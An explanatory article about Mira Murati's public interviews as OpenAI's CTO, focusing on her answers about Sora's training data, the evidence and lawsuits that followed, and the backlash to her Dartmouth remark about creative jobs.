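# Mira Murati's public interviews as OpenAI's chief technology officer, 2023 to 2024

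## Murati's role at OpenAI and her interviews of 2023 and 2024

Mira Murati was chief technology officer (CTO) of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, from May 2022 to September 2024. During 2023 and 2024 she gave at least fifteen public interviews and stage talks about the company's products and intentions. Two answers from 2024 drew most of the attention. In an on-camera interview with a newspaper columnist, she could not say whether OpenAI had trained its text-to-video model, Sora, on YouTube videos. Answering a trustee of her old university on stage, she said that some creative jobs "maybe" should not have existed. The difference between these settings affects how much readers can infer from either quotation.

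### OpenAI and the job of its chief technology officer

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In an April 2023 interview with the Associated Press, which also ran as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, Murati defined AGI as highly autonomous systems with "human-level capability" that can produce significant economic output. In 2019 OpenAI restructured so that it could raise capital while the nonprofit's board kept control, according to *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft became its largest investor.

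Murati joined OpenAI in 2018 and became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in 2020, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced her appointment as CTO on 5 May 2022. In *OpenAI leadership team update*, Altman (2022) wrote that she had led the research, product and partnership functions for 18 months and had brought them together for the release of DALL·E, which makes images from written descriptions.

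A CTO is usually responsible for a company's technology, and Murati's role was broad even by that standard. By the time of her Associated Press interview, she led the research, product and safety teams. The agency credited her with leading the development and launch of ChatGPT, DALL·E and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. In *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT* (2025), an interview transcript on CEOInterviews.AI, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asks what a CTO does. Murati describes guiding teams, planning for the longer term, finding gaps and making sure the teams have enough support.

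That is a manager's job, and other people held related posts. Altman's 2022 announcement assigned Greg Brockman, the company's president, to work on training its flagship systems, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. Murati was therefore responsible for products whose training she did not necessarily handle herself, which is relevant when an interviewer asks her what went into one of them.

Murati's tenure as CTO was interrupted once, on Friday 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and made her interim chief executive. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reported that he was the company's third chief executive in three days. Altman soon returned. "Mira will return to her role as CTO," he wrote to staff in a message that OpenAI published as Altman and Taylor's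 *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Metz (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, dates that announcement to 29 November.

Murati announced her resignation on 25 September 2024. She wanted "the time and space" to do her "own exploration", according to O'Brien's *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (2024). Two research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced their departures on the same day, and Altman told employees that the three had decided independently. Six months later OpenAI still had no plan to hire another CTO, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025). Murati now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and appeared as its chief executive in Bloomberg's interview *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026).

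### Why she came to speak for the company

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as what it called a research preview. The underlying technology was several months old, and business customers already had access to it. Murati told the Associated Press that the company had adapted the model to dialogue, tried it with a small trusted group and found that it needed a public release to learn more about how people would use the model. Nobody at OpenAI expected the scale of the response. ChatGPT reached more than 100 million monthly users in two months, and Murati recalled in *Who is Mira Murati?*, a magazine profile by Robison and Lev-Ram (2023), that the company's preparations became irrelevant within hours.

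Altman remained the usual public face of OpenAI. He spent part of 2023 talking to Congress about regulation, while Murati, according to Robison and Lev-Ram, took on more of the work of explaining new product versions to the public. She was still "not a household name" that October, according to *Meet the 34-year-old CTO behind OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (Lev-Ram and Abrams, 2023).

Her role at the company probably explains much of this. A profile in Fast Company Middle East said she led OpenAI's strategy of testing its tools in public. The company calls this strategy iterative deployment. It releases a system in stages to growing numbers of users so that problems show up and its staff can correct them. The public therefore sees faults early, and Murati, who ran the releases, was well placed to explain them.

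### The terms she used

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from a very large number of examples, called training data. One such program is ChatGPT, which Murati described in TIME's *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* as "a big neural net that's been trained to predict the next word". A neural net is a program with a vast number of internal numerical settings, which training adjusts gradually to improve its predictions. Murati went on to say that the model may make up facts. This can happen because a likely next word is not always correct, and engineers call these errors hallucinations.

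Training data shapes what a model produces, sometimes in ways its makers do not foresee. Murati told the Associated Press that her teams changed the ratio of female to male images in DALL·E's training data to reduce bias in its pictures. Many of the images involved turned out to be sexual, which produced a different bias, and the teams had to adjust the mixture again. In the Fortune profile, she said that thinking about data starts before a prototype exists.

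Red teaming means testing a model before release by trying to make it produce harmful or faulty output. Murati explained the sequence to Robison and Lev-Ram. If a prototype is very good at photorealistic faces, for instance, the testers find out how much harm someone could do with them. The developers then add restrictions and check the output again, because heavy restrictions can make a product useless. DALL·E 3, which OpenAI was then introducing, refused some requests for faces with characteristics the company defined as sensitive. Murati expected the rules to loosen as her teams learned more.

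Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. One method, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Murati summarised this for the Associated Press by saying that the company tries to "amplify" good behaviour and "de-amplify" bad behaviour.

### What a quotation from each kind of interview can show

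The written question-and-answer pieces are the easiest to quote and the furthest from her actual speech. The Associated Press and Fortune both said they had edited the text for length and clarity. In the Fortune interview, Murati says that the downside of competition in AI is "a race to the bottom on safety". When the interviewer remarks that this is a big downside, she agrees, says that each company must commit to resisting the pressure, and adds that competition is also good because it can push progress. The large display quotation on the same page joins these two answers into one statement, omitting the interviewer's remark and her point in favour of competition. Elsewhere, the editors inserted "[only]" into her sentence about the chance that AI ends civilisation.

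All of this alters the emphasis but does not reverse her meaning. A reader of an edited interview can fairly conclude that Murati took a position, but can be much less certain how readily she offered it and in exactly what words.

Filmed interviews preserve Murati's voice, pauses and face, but an editor chooses which parts to keep and may add narration. In The Circuit with Emily Chang's *Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT*, a narrator introduces her as "a chief architect behind OpenAI's strategy" before she has said anything of substance. The interview about Sora exists both as a film and as a podcast episode, The Wall Street Journal's *How OpenAI Made Sora, Its Text-to-Video AI Tool*. Edited footage is good evidence that she said the words it contains and of how she looked while saying them, but weaker evidence that she said nothing more on the subject, because a fuller answer may have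 been cut.

Murati gave some of the filmed and staged interviews jointly with Altman, so a reader has to check which of them was speaking. ABC News interviewed both about GPT-4 in March 2023. The title of its long video, *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society* (2023), mentions both, but Good Morning America's written report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), leads with Altman alone. They also appeared together that October at Tech Live, a Wall Street Journal conference in Laguna Beach, California. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) includes a photograph of them there. The newspaper advertises its podcast *Tech Live 2023* (2023) as covering AGI and future models and *A Conversation with OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Mira Murati* as covering jobs and data, but both seem to come from the same conversation.

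In a live interview before an audience in June 2024, the journalist Kara Swisher returned to Murati's answer about Sora and asked whether she shouldn't have known. On with Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears* (2024) circulates with a machine transcript that turns "red teamers" into "red tumors" and drops some negatives. When Swisher raises a lawsuit by The New York Times, the transcript has Murati reply "I can comment on the lawsuit specifically", but the rest of her answer makes sense only with "can't". The same fault affects her reply about Sora. Anyone who wants to quote the interview exactly needs the recording.

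Other hosts had reasons to be kind. Kevin Scott, who interviewed her for the podcast *Behind the Tech* (2023), was Microsoft's CTO. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) recorded *AI Revolution* at its own live event. OpenAI itself hosted the session at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival, and the programme notes in *Love the Work* (2024) said it would show why AI is "not a competitor but a collaborator". A trustee of Dartmouth College, where Murati had studied engineering, moderated the event there. About 200 people attended, and she was to receive an honorary degree the next day, according to Dartmouth's *Mira Murati Th’12 Shares Optimism for AI’s Future* (2024).

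Talks like these often run long, so a full recording gives plenty of context for any one sentence. Hard questions are rarer, so a claim that goes unchallenged has not necessarily been tested. An awkward remark is somewhat better evidence of what Murati thought, because no hostile questioner drew it out of her, but it may still be only loose phrasing in a relaxed conversation.

### The main interviews

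Some of the interviews' dates can mislead. TIME's interview does not give the day of publication, but it was out by 5 February 2023, when Mollman (2023) covered it for Fortune in *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. ‘can be used by bad actors,’*. WIRED spoke to Murati in July 2023, so she does not discuss the leadership crisis in that interview, though it was published on 17 November, the day she became interim chief executive, as The Jerusalem Post noted. The April 2025 date on the transcript of Chang's programme is the date of a repost, made after Murati had left OpenAI. The Swisher podcast and the Johns Hopkins University event are the same interview, which Podnews' *Kara Swisher Launches AI Interview Series at Johns Hopkins University Bloomberg Center* announced for 10 June 2024.

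The table also includes an appearance at The Atlantic Festival, which The Blaze covered in *AI could become 'extremely addictive' and 'enslave' people*, and a dinner conversation in Fortune's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati responds to Elon Musk calling Apple partnership* (2024). The date of the Dartmouth talk comes from the college's notice, *AI Everywhere*.

| Date | Interviewer and occasion | Chief subject | Form |
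|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 February 2023 | TIME, business newsletter | ChatGPT's weaknesses, education, regulation | Written question-and-answer |
| March 2023 | Rebecca Jarvis, ABC News, with Altman | GPT-4 and the risks of AI | Filmed |
| April 2023 | Matt O'Brien, Associated Press, in SecurityWeek | AGI, safeguards, the release of ChatGPT | Edited question-and-answer |
| 2023, after the release of GPT-4 | Emily Chang, The Circuit with Emily Chang | ChatGPT's launch, risks and rewards | Filmed, with narration |
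| 11 July 2023 (published) | Kevin Scott, Behind the Tech | Her path into technology, responsible deployment | Podcast with a business partner |
| July 2023 (published 17 November) | WIRED, as reported by The Jerusalem Post | Her route to OpenAI, AGI | Press interview |
| August 2023 | Martin Casado, a16z, San Francisco | The story of ChatGPT's release | Investor's stage talk |
| September 2023 | The Atlantic Festival, Washington, in The Blaze | The danger of addictive AI | Stage interview |
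| 5 October 2023 (published) | Robison and Lev-Ram, Fortune | DALL·E 3, competition, copyright, safety | Profile with edited question-and-answer |
| October 2023 | Joanna Stern, The Wall Street Journal, Tech Live, with Altman | AGI, future models, jobs, data | Live interview |
| March 2024 | Joanna Stern, The Wall Street Journal | How Sora works | Filmed |
| 8 June 2024 | Jeffrey Blackburn, Dartmouth | AI's effects on society and work | University stage talk |
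| 10 June 2024 | Kara Swisher, Johns Hopkins, Washington, in On with Kara Swisher | Apple partnership, training data, disinformation, safety | Live interview, then podcast |
| June 2024 (video dated 12 June) | Michal Lev-Ram, Fortune dinner, San Francisco | Apple partnership, customer trust | Stage interview |
| 17 June 2024 | David Droga, head of the agency Accenture Song, Cannes Lions, in Love the Work | AI and human creativity | Stage talk hosted by OpenAI |

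## The Wall Street Journal interview and whether Sora was trained on YouTube videos

Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at The Wall Street Journal, published her filmed interview with Murati on 13 March 2024, about a month after OpenAI first showed Sora. The questions about training data came a little over four minutes in and took up a small part of the film. According to the chapter list in *OpenAI's CTO Discusses Sora's Breakthroughs with WSJ*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the two first reviewed some of Sora's videos and later discussed the risks and ways to recognise AI-generated video. The newspaper wrote in its summary, reproduced in AllSides' *OpenAI Made Me Crazy Videos* (2024), that Murati had explained how Sora works but "ducked questions about how the model was trained".

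### Sora's clips, cost and release

OpenAI had generated several clips for the newspaper. In one, a mermaid reviews a smartphone with a crab as her assistant. In another, a bull walks through a china shop. McKay reports in *Mira Murati Provides Insight into OpenAI's Sora AI Video Tool* that a 20-second clip at 720p took a few minutes to generate and had no sound, which OpenAI planned to add.

The clips also had faults. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Controversial Interview About Sora* points out that hands moved wrongly, the bull broke nothing, and a yellow taxi turned into a grey sedan. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which describes the model's data and safeguards, explains that Sora is a diffusion model, which starts from something like television static and removes the noise over many steps until a video appears. This method is meant to produce a plausible picture, but it doesn't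 guarantee that china breaks when a bull walks into it.

Murati said Sora was still "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL·E. Fortune reported that her teams had focused on capability first and would now work on bringing the cost down to a similar level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati doesn't know what data Sora was trained on*, a release was "definitely planned for this year" but might take some months. Murati expected Sora to have restrictions like those on DALL·E 3, which refuses to depict public figures.

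Stern said in the film that Sora was going through red teaming, which is consistent with OpenAI's later account. Testers tried a version without the final safeguards early in 2024, and between September and December outside testers in nine countries produced more than 15,000 generations. They found, for example, that a medical or science-fiction setting in the prompt weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more.

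Stern also asked whether Murati was comfortable releasing Sora before the American elections in November. Murati answered that misinformation was "certainly a consideration" and that OpenAI would not release anything it did not feel confident about when it came to elections around the world. The company released Sora on 9 December 2024, about five weeks after the vote, when Murati had already left. The timing fits her answer, but the delay may have had other causes, such as cost or testing.

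Before the release, OpenAI slightly changed its plan to mark Sora's videos with watermarks and metadata. Artists with early access said a visible watermark got in their way, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without one and kept the embedded information about the videos' origin. Sora 2, which added sound, followed in September 2025. A note to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* states that the Sora product has not been available since 26 April 2026.

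### The answers about training data

Stern began by asking what data OpenAI had used to train Sora. "We used publicly available data and licensed data," Murati replied, according to the transcript in *OpenAI's Mira Murati says she is "not sure"*, published by Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The Decoder noted that the wording came from OpenAI's announcement of the model.

Asked whether that meant videos on YouTube, Murati said, "I'm actually not sure about that." The Hindu described her expression at this point as confused, and VentureBeat wrote that she "scrunched up her face".

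Stern then asked about videos on Facebook and Instagram. Murati said that if such videos were "publicly available to use" they might be in the data, and added, "I'm not sure. I'm not confident about it." She had not used the words "to use" earlier, and she did not explain whether she meant videos that anyone can watch or videos that anyone may use to build a product.

Finally Stern asked about Shutterstock, a stock image and video library, and mentioned its deal with OpenAI. The companies had announced a six-year agreement on training data in July 2023. "I'm just not going to go into the details," Murati answered, and repeated that the data was publicly available or licensed. After the interview she confirmed that the licensed data included material from Shutterstock.

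### Critics and defenders

The clip went viral within days. Stern had encouraged this a little, promising viewers "non-answers" about YouTube when she advertised the interview on X.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of OpenAI, thought it "all but inconceivable" that a CTO would not know what her company had used. In *OpenAI's Lies and Half-Truths*, he read her first answer as an admission that OpenAI licensed some material and "took whatever else we could find". He put her answer at the end of a list of company statements, going back to 2015, that he considered less than candid. The list gives reasons to distrust OpenAI in general, but Marcus offered no information of his own about Sora's data.

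Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and AI researcher turned activist, posted a video of monkeys stealing hubcaps with the caption "when your data is publicly available". The joke contains a serious argument, that being able to reach something doesn't give you the right to take it.

Paul Roetzer, who founded the Marketing AI Institute and used to work in public relations, was baffled that nobody had prepared Murati for such an obvious question. He was sure she knew the answer.

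Hardly anyone defended her outright. The Decoder acknowledged that a CTO may not be involved in day-to-day development and that Sora was still unfinished, but it found "I'm not sure" unconvincing in a prepared interview. VentureBeat thought Murati was never going to give details while OpenAI faced copyright suits. That excuses her for declining to answer, but not for appearing unsure. On OpenAI's developer forum, the first replies to the post about the interview discussed how quickly Sora could make a clip.

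### Whether she did not know or would not say

Murati's comments about YouTube, Facebook and Instagram support the simplest explanation, that she did not know whether Sora was trained on videos from those sites. If her staff had gathered video through broad web crawls and ready-made collections, as the company later disclosed, an executive in her position might well have been unsure whether a particular site was included.

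That is easier to believe of Instagram than of YouTube. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in June 2023 that OpenAI "secretly used data from" YouTube to train some of its models, so the company had had reason to expect the question for nine months. Murati had also told Fortune in October 2023 that thinking about data starts before a prototype exists.

Her last answer suggests a decision not to say. The Shutterstock deal was public, Stern had just mentioned it, and Murati was able to confirm the use of its material soon afterwards. A rule against naming any source explains her refusal much better than ignorance does. Stern's follow-up also suggests a decision not to say, since it reported the confirmation about Shutterstock but nothing further about YouTube. Even if Murati didn't know the answer during the interview, OpenAI could have looked it up later that day.

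The third reading rests on circumstances, since nothing in the exchange refers to lawsuits. Authors and The New York Times were already suing OpenAI over the text it had used for ChatGPT, and anything Murati said about data could end up in a court filing, as her answers later did. This reading describes a motive for keeping quiet, and it is compatible with either of the other two.

Roetzer went further and took the silence as a sign of legal doubt. He asked why OpenAI wouldn't simply say it had used YouTube videos if it believed copyright law allowed it to train on them. But a company can be confident about copyright and still have good reason not to admit downloading the videos, because the admission could expose it to other claims, for breach of contract or for bypassing technical locks.

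On balance, Murati seems to have been keeping to agreed wording. She may well also have been unsure whether Sora was trained on YouTube videos, and the edited film cannot rule that out.

### What "publicly available" leaves open

OpenAI uses "publicly available data" to mean material that people can reach on the open internet. The phrase describes access to a video, not who owns it or what the owner or the website permits.

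A creator keeps the copyright in a video after posting it publicly. OpenAI argues that training on such material is fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Judge Sidney Stein has not yet decided this question in OpenAI's main copyright litigation, which combines about a dozen cases in Manhattan. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that models learn from works rather than reproduce them. The publishers reply that the training is unlicensed copying and that the resulting products compete with their work. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

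YouTube's terms of service are a contract, and they apply whatever the courts decide about fair use. They forbid downloading or reproducing videos unless the service expressly allows it, or YouTube and, where applicable, the rights holders have agreed in writing. A company could therefore break the terms by downloading a video even if its maker did not object. Permission from YouTube alone would not settle the question of copyright, because people upload films and programmes they do not own.

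### Evidence since the interview

Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, was the first to respond from YouTube's side. He told Bloomberg in April 2024 that downloading transcripts or "video bits" would be a "clear violation" of YouTube's terms. He also said he did not know whether OpenAI had done it, according to *OpenAI could be in a 'clear violation' of YouTube's terms of service* (Confino, 2024). His comments are good evidence of how YouTube interprets its own rules, but not of what OpenAI did. YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, also competes with OpenAI and has its own uses for the videos.

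The New York Times reported the same month that OpenAI had transcribed the audio of YouTube videos to get text for its language models. According to 9to5Google's summary, OpenAI transcribed over a million hours for GPT-4, and Google had also transcribed YouTube videos for its Gemini models. Stern had asked about Sora, which needed the moving pictures rather than the spoken words. The report makes it harder to believe that OpenAI regarded YouTube as off limits, but it does not show what Sora was trained on.

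In May 2024 a Bloomberg interviewer asked Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, to "clear up once and for all" whether the company had trained Sora on YouTube videos. Lightcap talked about a possible system for tracking content and letting creators opt in or out but never mentioned YouTube, and the interviewer concluded, "So no answer on YouTube, for now." OpenAI had had two months since Murati's interview to find out, so her uncertainty could no longer explain why the company didn't answer.

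Tim Brooks, then one of the leaders of the Sora project, told a hackathon in April 2024 that "you want to use all the data in its native format that exists". beSpacific's *OpenAI won’t say whose content trained its video tool* reproduces the remark from The Washington Post. The remark suggests that the project wanted a large amount of video, but Brooks was talking at least partly about format, such as keeping vertical clips vertical, and he did not name any source.

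OpenAI became somewhat more specific when it released Sora. In the system card, it wrote that the public data came "mostly" from "industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls", and it named Pond5, Shutterstock's video library, as a partner. Joanna Materzynska, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found in a study she co-wrote that more than 70 per cent of the public video datasets commonly used by AI researchers contained material scraped from YouTube. Sora therefore probably learned from some YouTube videos, but this is an inference, because OpenAI did not name the datasets. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* was vaguer, describing data as "publicly available on the internet" without naming sources.

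Others looked for traces of Sora's training data in its output. Okemwa, writing for Windows Central, described a Sora clip with a plant much like one in videos by the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, but accepted that this was not conclusive. TechCrunch found signs of video game footage, and OpenAI told TechCrunch only that it would "check with the team".

The Washington Post did this more systematically in September 2025, generating hundreds of videos, often from requests as basic as "universal studios intro". Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?* quotes the results at length. Sora closely imitated the Netflix series *Wednesday*, the game *Minecraft* and the animated logos of Hollywood studios, and it produced the marks of TikTok, the streaming site Twitch and the National Basketball Association. Materzynska told the newspaper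 that "the model is mimicking the training data."

The tests are strong evidence that some version of this material was in the training data, but much weaker evidence of how it got there. The same trailer may be on YouTube, on TikTok and in a research dataset, often because someone uploaded it without permission, and the Post warned that a lookalike clip does not prove OpenAI copied from the owner. Netflix and Twitch said they had no training partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood said the company trains on publicly available data "consistent with fair use", which added a legal position to Murati's answer but still did not name any site.

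The newest disclosure, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, concerns another model. OpenAI prepared it for the European Union and dated it 2 September 2026. The company ticked the highest box for video, "more than 1 million hours", and described the material as publicly available and "represented in part through transcripts, captions, or metadata". In the field for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, OpenAI entered categories such as "community and general-interest sites" and named no video site. The summary shows how OpenAI now discloses its sources, but it is not evidence of what Sora was trained on, because it does not cover Sora and GPT-6 Astra produces text.

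### The lawsuits

David Millette, who posts videos on YouTube, filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in 2024. The case, Millette v. OpenAI, concerned the transcription of YouTube videos for language models, so it is more relevant to the New York Times report than to Sora.

Ted Entertainment v. OpenAI is about Sora itself. The company behind the h3h3 Productions channel and two makers of golf videos filed it in California on 3 April 2026. They are suing under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, not for copyright infringement. YouTube keeps one address for the page a viewer sees and a hidden, scrambled one for the video file, which its own player unscrambles. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI used a program such as yt-dlp to unscramble these hidden addresses, and repeatedly changed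 its own IP addresses so that YouTube could not block it.

They allege much of this "on information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. Their main argument starts from the system card. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) names four datasets that the plaintiffs regard as industry standard: HD-VG-130M, HD-VILA-100M, Panda-70M and HowTo100M. Each lists YouTube clips but does not include the video files, so anyone who trains on it has to fetch the videos. The plaintiffs found their own work in the lists, including 285 videos from one h3h3 channel in HD-VILA-100M alone. They add that two independent teams trying to reproduce Sora trained on Panda-70M.

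The argument has gaps. Those teams had no access to OpenAI's data, so their choice of a public dataset is weak evidence of what OpenAI used. The paper introducing Panda-70M is dated 29 February 2024, two weeks after OpenAI first showed Sora. OpenAI could have used the dataset for the version released in December, but probably not for the one Murati discussed with Stern.

The plaintiffs quote Murati's first answer, stopping before the words "and licensed data", and call her reply about YouTube a deliberate evasion. They cite Lightcap in the same way. The interview thus supports their claim that OpenAI concealed its sources, but it is not direct evidence that the company scraped YouTube.

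OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2026) sets out OpenAI's three arguments: that videos open to public streaming have no access control to circumvent, that YouTube's measures restrict copying and not access, and that the plaintiffs have not adequately alleged that the measures were in place at the time. OpenAI does not deny in these arguments that it downloaded the videos, but a motion to dismiss is not the place to do so. Judge Beth Labson Freeman has a hearing scheduled for 17 December 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

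Judges allowed similar suits against Snap, ByteDance, Apple and Runway to proceed in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026), *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), and Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so none of these judges found that a company scraped YouTube.

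## The Dartmouth remark about creative jobs

Three months after the Sora interview, Murati returned to Dartmouth College, where she made the remark about creative jobs. She spoke to about 200 people at the Thayer School of Engineering on 8 June 2024, after the school's investiture ceremony. The moderator, trustee Jeffrey Blackburn, had been an executive at Amazon and other media and technology companies.

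### The question and the full answer

According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Connecticut, the exchange began with a question about whether OpenAI's tools could write a film script or even make the film. "It certainly can do that as a tool," Murati replied. She expected people to collaborate with it and expand their creativity.

Her reason, quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI CTO*, was that people see creativity as something "only accessible to very few talented people", and that these tools "lower the barrier for anyone to think of themselves as creative".

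About half an hour into the video, Murati said, "Some creative jobs maybe will go away, but maybe they shouldn't have ...". She finished the sentence with a condition, "if the content that comes out of it is not very high quality". She then returned to her theme that AI, as a tool for education and creativity, would expand people's intelligence and imagination.

Reporters disagree about what prompted the remark. Business Today's *Some creative jobs may go away* (2024) says Murati was answering a question about job losses. Lake's Fortune article *AI could kill creative jobs* (2024) places the comment in a discussion of the entertainment industry, which fits CNBC's version better. If CNBC is right, Murati brought up jobs herself while making an optimistic case for the tools.

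Most editors dropped the condition. It is missing from Lake's article, from Business Today's and from Fox Business' *OpenAI CTO says AI may fill some creative industry jobs*. One exception was Windows Central's *As the AI 'grim reaper' haunts more creative jobs*, which kept a shortened form of it even in the headline. The condition narrows Murati's claim to jobs that produce poor work, though the claim is still harsh and she did not say which jobs she meant. Without it, she seems to be saying that whichever creative jobs AI eliminates were probably unnecessary.

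### What else she said about creative work

Blackburn also asked which industries AI would affect most. "Everything," Murati said, adding that physical work might take a little longer than cognitive work. She declined to predict the effect on employment in any detail, saying that she was "not an economist" and that "we don't really understand the impact" yet, but she expected some jobs to be lost and others gained. She thought the jobs most likely to disappear were "strictly repetitive" ones in which people were not advancing creativity or solving problems.

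Joy Buolamwini, an AI researcher who wrote *Unmasking AI*, raised the question of consent. Many artists and writers object to companies training models on their work without asking. Murati answered that OpenAI gives people "a lot of control" over how its products use their data, and that users can have their data removed from the training set. She added that the company was experimenting with tools to let people be "compensated for data contribution".

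The part about control did not address Buolamwini's question, because a ChatGPT setting helps people who use ChatGPT, and an illustrator whose pictures OpenAI collected from the open internet may never have had an account. The part about payment is more relevant, but it described an experiment and did not specify rates, dates or who would be eligible.

Murati also spoke about a recent dispute over a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's. OpenAI had stopped using the voice in May after Johansson objected. Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, summarises her point as a reminder that things can get messy when computers sound like real people. Murati proposed iterative deployment, OpenAI's usual remedy.

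Golec wrote that article for the engineering school. It covers the repetitive tasks, the payments to creators and the Johansson voice, but leaves out the remark about jobs that "shouldn't have been there". The school published it on 10 June, well before the controversy, so Golec was not trying to contain one. He may not have found the remark notable, or may have left it out because it was unflattering to a guest who was receiving an honorary degree that weekend.

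### How the clip spread

The remark attracted little attention until Dartmouth Engineering put the full video on YouTube later in the month. The X user @tsarnick then posted the short clip, according to No Film School's *OpenAI’s CTO Says “Some Creative Jobs Maybe Will Go Away”*. By 21 June the remark had an entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture. The entry, *OpenAI's Mira Murati Says AI May Kill Some Jobs* (2024), compared Murati to Lord Farquaad, the *Shrek* villain who is willing to let others die for his plans. Know Your Meme and CNBC both date the talk to 19 June, perhaps because they mistook the video's date for the event's.

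One reply to the clip accused Murati of "saying the quiet part out loud", and Global Nerdy's *OpenAI CTO says “maybe some creative jobs shouldn’t exist”* used much the same phrase. The web comic Penny Arcade (2024) based its strip of 1 July on the remark. The accompanying post recalled her answer about Sora's training data and objected that AI companies "get to determine which jobs those are". Two years later, Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived the quotation for TechRadar in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI CTO, Mira Murati*, again under a headline that omitted the condition.

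### The objections

The most common complaint was that OpenAI's models had learned from the work of the people Murati seemed to be dismissing. Velasco reports in *OpenAI CTO Says AI Could Kill Creative Jobs* that this complaint made up a large part of the backlash. Will Elliott, a Dartmouth student, made the same point in his student newspaper column, *OpenAI’s Mira Murati has it all wrong*, where he compared her to a person saying "they'd be better off if their parents were never born".

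This is a strong argument that OpenAI owes creative workers something. If their work was good enough to train a commercial product, it is odd for an OpenAI executive to suggest that some of it was not worth paying for. But the argument does not show that the jobs will or should survive, because a person can deserve payment for past work even if nobody needs more of it.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of technology companies, quoted the remark on his blog, Pluralistic (2024), to explain why many creative workers were cheering on the copyright suits against AI companies. Doctorow thought the suits rested on a weak theory of copyright, and feared that a win for the plaintiffs would narrow fair use for everyone, including libraries and archives that copy the web.

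Elliott did quote the condition, and thought it made the remark worse. He argued that Murati was "conflating job performance with the jobs themselves". If a newspaper prints a bad film review, in his view, it should find a better reviewer, not conclude that nobody should review films. He also faulted Blackburn for not asking her what she meant, and reminded readers that executives on stage are partly there to sell.

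The critic Paris Marx, who writes the newsletter Disconnect, asked who decides what is "not very high quality". Marx noted that many people would say the same of AI-generated pictures, and suspected that technology executives would undervalue critical or uncommercial art. In a post on X quoted by PetaPixel, Giovanni Colantonio attacked Murati's optimism, arguing that a person who asks a machine for a picture isn't creating anything, so the tool "kneecaps creativity".

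Velasco's criticism was milder. He thought Murati should have named the jobs she had in mind, and that she had done much better at Cannes Lions, where she described AI as assistance to artists. That was her standard message, and most of what she said at Dartmouth matches it. She spoke at Cannes on 17 June, before the clip had spread, so her gentler wording there was not a response to the criticism.

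### Her reply on X

Murati replied in a long post on X around 22 June. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Says Realizing AI’s Potential Is Not Guaranteed* (Benjamin, 2024) quotes her as writing, "AI has the potential to democratize creativity on an unprecedented scale." She also said that OpenAI worked with artists, designers and storytellers, and that the technology would fulfil its promise only if companies built and used it responsibly.

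The passage closest to the Dartmouth remark appears in 80 Level's *AI is Going to Kill "Some Creative Jobs", According to OpenAI's CTO*. Murati compared AI to the spreadsheet, which changed the work of accountants and bookkeepers. She said AI could write online advertisements or make "generic images and templates". She distinguished "temporary creative tasks" from those that "add lasting meaning and value to society". If AI took over the repetitive parts, she wrote, artists could concentrate on the choices that mattered most to them.

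The reply changed her position in two ways. At Dartmouth she had talked about jobs disappearing, but in the reply she talked about tasks, so an artist might keep the job and lose only the dull part of it. She also made permanence, rather than quality, the measure of valuable creative work. A well-designed poster for one weekend's concert would meet the standard she set at Dartmouth but might not meet the one in her post.

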